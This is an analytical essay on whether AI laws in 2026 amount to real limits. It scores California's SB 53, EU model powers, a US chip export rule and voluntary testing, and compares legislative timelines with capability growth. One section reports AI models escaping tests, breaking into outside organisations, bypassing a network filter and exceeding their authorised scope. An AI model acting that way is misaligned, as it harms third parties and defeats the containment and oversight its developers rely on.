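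Still, a large developer can gain from regulation. It already writes safety frameworks and pays for tests, so a law that requires them costs it little and may burden a smaller rival more. A federal ceiling on state rules would also protect it from stricter states. In May, Leading the Future announced support for Obernolte as one of its "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Two months later he introduced a bill that included both a power to halt models and a ceiling on state rules. The group may have thought that a good trade, but its support can't prove this because it came before the bill was introduced.

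OpenAI's record shows that a general call for regulation is weak evidence that a company will support a particular bill. A year after Sam Altman endorsed licences in the Senate, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in 2026 it asked California for stricter monitoring. OpenAI may have changed its mind as its models became more dangerous, but Altman's appeal for licences put no burden on the company, whereas SB 1047 could have delayed a product.

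A developer can ask for regulation out of self-interest and still be sincere. It may want to slow down but fear losing customers to a rival that doesn't, much as a country may fear that another will break its cap, so it wants a rule that also binds its competitors. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is more suspicious, particularly of companies that want an antitrust exemption along with regulation, because permission to agree on safety could also help them limit competition.

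Developers and safety advocates agree most on rules that fall short of a limit. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both sides already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Trahan's new version will be a harder test once she publishes the text. A developer that mainly wants a single rulebook has reason to oppose a floor, because states could keep adding to it. A developer that supports the floor, along with a power to halt its own models, would be accepting restrictions that a general call for regulation does not involve.

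## Judging whether small changes have become a limit

Governments have added so many AI rules since 2023 that people can easily mistake their number for progress toward a limit. Political scientists have had a similar problem judging gradual change. In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) complained that work on drift, conversion and layering lacked clear indicators for telling them apart. They proposed observable indicators for several of these modes and checked them against existing studies in political economy.

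### Signs of each mode

Scholars have used "layering" especially loosely. *Institutional Layering* (van der Heijden 2011) reviewed sixty years of writing on the concept and found that it had changed bit by bit. *Studying Incremental Institutional Change* (van der Heijden and Kuhlmann 2017) analysed the peer-reviewed empirical studies that applied the ideas of Thelen and her collaborators between 2005 and 2015. It found considerable support for three common criticisms: the concepts are unclear, the model of who acts is too static, and the theory has little analytical power. Scholars had tried to fix these faults by stretching the old terms or inventing new ones, which weakened the theory further.

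AI policies can be classified just as loosely. The White House accord, Europe's code of practice and the Illinois audit duty could all be called layering because they add to existing law, but only the Illinois duty binds developers that haven't signed anything.

A stricter test for layering would require a new provision in force beside an old one, and some sign that the new one is growing, such as more staff, more cases or more companies covered. The federal reporting rule of 2024 would fail this test because BIS never finished it. For conversion, the test would require an official act, such as a complaint or a licence decision, that applies unchanged words to something they did not cover before, as when BIS placed a licence requirement on rented computing.

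In drift, a rule's text stays the same while an outside measure changes, such as the share of the ten most capable models that fall under a compute threshold. A claim that somebody caused the drift on purpose would also need evidence of a blocked attempt to update the rule.

An observer can use these signs to show that a rule changed and how, but needs a separate test to show that the change amounts to a limit.

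### Six questions

The test below asks six questions about a rule and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover the activity? | No frontier training, release or supply | Some of it | Most of it |
| Can it stop or delay the activity? | No | Only in narrow cases | Officials can refuse or halt it |
| Who must act? | Nobody; the company may opt out | An official must step in | The company must wait for permission |
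| What is the penalty against revenue? | None | Under 1% of a year's revenue | 1% or more, or loss of essential supplies |
| Has it changed a real decision? | No public case | A company changed its safeguards or terms | A company stopped or delayed training, a release or a sale |
| Would it survive a change of government? | An instruction can end it | Officials must issue a new rule | A legislature must vote |

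Adding up the points would be a mistake, because a rule that gets none for power to stop is not a limit, however well it does on the other questions. A rule that gets points there is a limit on paper, and becomes one in practice once a company has had to hold something back because of it. The cut-offs involve judgement, particularly the 1% line for penalties, so it is sensible for two people to score a rule separately and compare results.

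### Four instruments compared

These scores reflect the position in early December 2026.

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU powers over general-purpose models | November 2026 chip rule | CAISI's voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Power to stop or delay | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Who must act | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Changed a real decision | 0 | 0 | Too early | 0 |
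| Survives a change of government | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

SB 53 applies to the largest models, but it loses a point for coverage because it did not cover the year's best-known incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It scores zero for power to stop because the state can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework but cannot make it hold back a model. To impose a fine, the attorney general must sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic would earn that in about eight minutes at an annualised revenue of $65 billion. No developer is publicly known to have delayed a model because of the law. SB 53 scores better on durability because California's next governor, who takes office in January 2027, cannot repeal it alone, though Congress could override it.

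California's largest case against a frontier developer so far appears to rest on other laws. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the grounds as public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, both of which California prohibited long before frontier AI. This is conversion by the strict indicator, because an official has applied old words to a new danger in a public complaint. Courts can order a defendant to end a public nuisance, so the case could in principle limit OpenAI more than SB 53 does. If a judge barred the company from certain tests until it had better containment, the table would need a separate column for nuisance law.

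SB 53 would score higher on power to stop if legislators let officials block a release. It would score higher on changed decisions if a developer's internal documents showed that the company had held back a model to avoid breaking its own framework.

The European Commission's powers cover only models on the European market, so they get one point for coverage. The Commission can stop a model by having it withdrawn, but the developer can carry on until the Commission does so. A fine of 3% would cost Anthropic almost $2 billion at the same revenue, or about 11 days' income. There has been no public withdrawal, which is unsurprising because the powers began only in August 2026. Repeal would need both the Parliament and the member states to agree.

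One withdrawal, or one release that a developer postponed to satisfy the Commission, would be enough to give these powers two points for changed decisions. Several years of obvious violations without action would be a good reason to lower the score for power to stop.

The chip rule gets one point for coverage because it applies to computing power for companies from restricted countries, not to American developers. It is broad within that field. WilmerHale notes that it has no exception for data centres that American companies operate, and National Law Review explains that BIS can also require a licence by informing a company that it needs one. A supplier above the threshold has to wait for permission, so the rule can have an effect without BIS first discovering a violation.

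Under the 2018 export law, the civil fine for a violation can reach twice the value of the transaction. For a sale of 800 chips at $30,000 each, the fine would be up to $48 million. Nvidia would hardly notice it, but a small data-centre operator, which could also lose access to American chips, would.

The first good evidence of whether the rule changes decisions should come after 17 February 2027, the deadline for existing operators to get a licence. Refused applications and cancelled contracts would show that the rule works as a limit. If BIS approved almost every application, a score of two for power to stop would be hard to defend. The rule scores one for durability because BIS can repeal it without Congress and could stop enforcing it even sooner. Either step is less likely for now because, according to Lau and colleagues, Senate Democrats have promised to investigate both Nvidia's leadership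 and the Trump administration. The durability score would rise to two if Congress put the controls on remote access into law.

CAISI's testing scores points only for coverage, which is the widest because five leading developers have signed agreements with the institute. The wide coverage and the zeros elsewhere are probably connected, since a company can easily accept a test whose result it can ignore. The institute survived the change of president in 2025, but with a new name and purpose, and a future president could order it closed. It would earn two points for changed decisions if a developer announced that it had delayed a release because of the institute's findings. The other zeros would change only if a law made testing compulsory or made release depend on the results.

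### The stops that did happen

Developers did stop some work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) adds that OpenAI strengthened containment, extended monitoring and slowed some training while it evaluated its safeguards. Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests and broken into three outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

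On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then announced another pause, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to earlier incidents instead.

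Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

There is no sign that a regulator ordered any of these stops, but the law may still have had some influence. If OpenAI's own framework required stronger safeguards for its newest models, the company would have risked a fine under SB 53 by carrying on without them. California had also opened a formal investigation in August, and the FTC had begun an inquiry over the summer. OpenAI's lawyers may well have advised caution.

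The evidence against a large role for AI-specific duties is stronger. The possible fine was tiny compared with the cost of pausing. OpenAI announced its September pause before California served its subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and the lawsuit came seven weeks later.

OpenAI's request that California require monitoring during training also suggests that SB 53 did not clearly require it. Large developers must already assess the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use, as Diario TI points out, but this duty does not require them to pause.

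Legal duties specific to AI therefore probably played at most a small part. Fear of lawsuits, lost customers and harsher laws may have mattered more, and genuine alarm inside the companies may have too. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. Documents that emerge in California's lawsuit could change this assessment.

The pauses score almost the opposite of the laws on the six questions. They changed decisions, which none of the four instruments has yet clearly done, but they score nothing on who must act, penalties or durability. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August without anyone's permission. The clearest case of officials stopping something was BIS's June order, which used export powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

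### Legal speed and technical speed

The EU took about 63 months to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to enforcement powers over model providers in August 2026. The Act entered into force after 39 months, and enforcement began 24 months later. The comparison is slightly unfair because the original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives 44 months.

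The Diffusion Rule stayed in American regulations for 22 months without any enforcement, although the first four were a grace period for companies.

METR's time horizon is a common measure of technical speed. It estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long skilled people take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months, based on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

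The number of doublings during a legal process is its length divided by the doubling time.

| Legal process | Length | Doublings at 89 days | At 4 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 to SB 53 in force | 15 months | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| BIS's warning about rented chips to its remote access rule | 18 months | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Diffusion Rule in the regulations | 22 months | 7.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
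| EU proposal to enforcement powers | 63 months | 21.5 | 15.8 | 9.8 |

An agency might issue a warning when a model can manage one-hour tasks and follow it with a rule 18 months later. If task length doubles every four months, the model's successors will by then manage tasks of about 23 hours. At the slowest rate, they would manage tasks of about seven hours.

The two faster columns use rates from recent years, so their European figures do not describe what happened, and nobody knows how long those rates will last. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the latest models have kept to the trend. A model that can complete longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous. Still, even on the slowest estimate, the shortest legal process in the table lasted long enough for more than two doublings.

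Supporters of the gradual route can reply that the first step takes longest and makes later ones quicker. According to Diario TI, OpenAI now makes a similar argument under the name "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws become the basis for a national standard.

Suppose a country needs three steps to reach a limit: disclosure, then audits, then conditional permission. If each takes 24 months, the process takes 72 months, or 18 doublings at four months each. If each step after the first takes half as long as the one before, it takes 24 + 12 + 6 = 42 months, or 10.5 doublings. The limit would arrive 30 months sooner, but AI would still change a great deal before then.

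The evidence for shorter steps is mixed. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law three months after California's did, and Illinois's governor signed one about six months after that. But the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the later laws largely repeated the first. The Illinois law goes further by requiring audits, but that duty starts only in January 2028, 27 months after California's governor signed SB 53.

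BIS offers better support. It already had a statute, a definition of advanced chips and staff who handle licences, so its remote access rule took effect three days after its release. An agency that already has the power to refuse can extend it in days, although creating that power can take years.

Existing law can also make it quicker to weaken a rule. The EU took 39 months to bring the AI Act into force, but only about eight to propose, agree and bring into force the amendments that postponed its high-risk duties.
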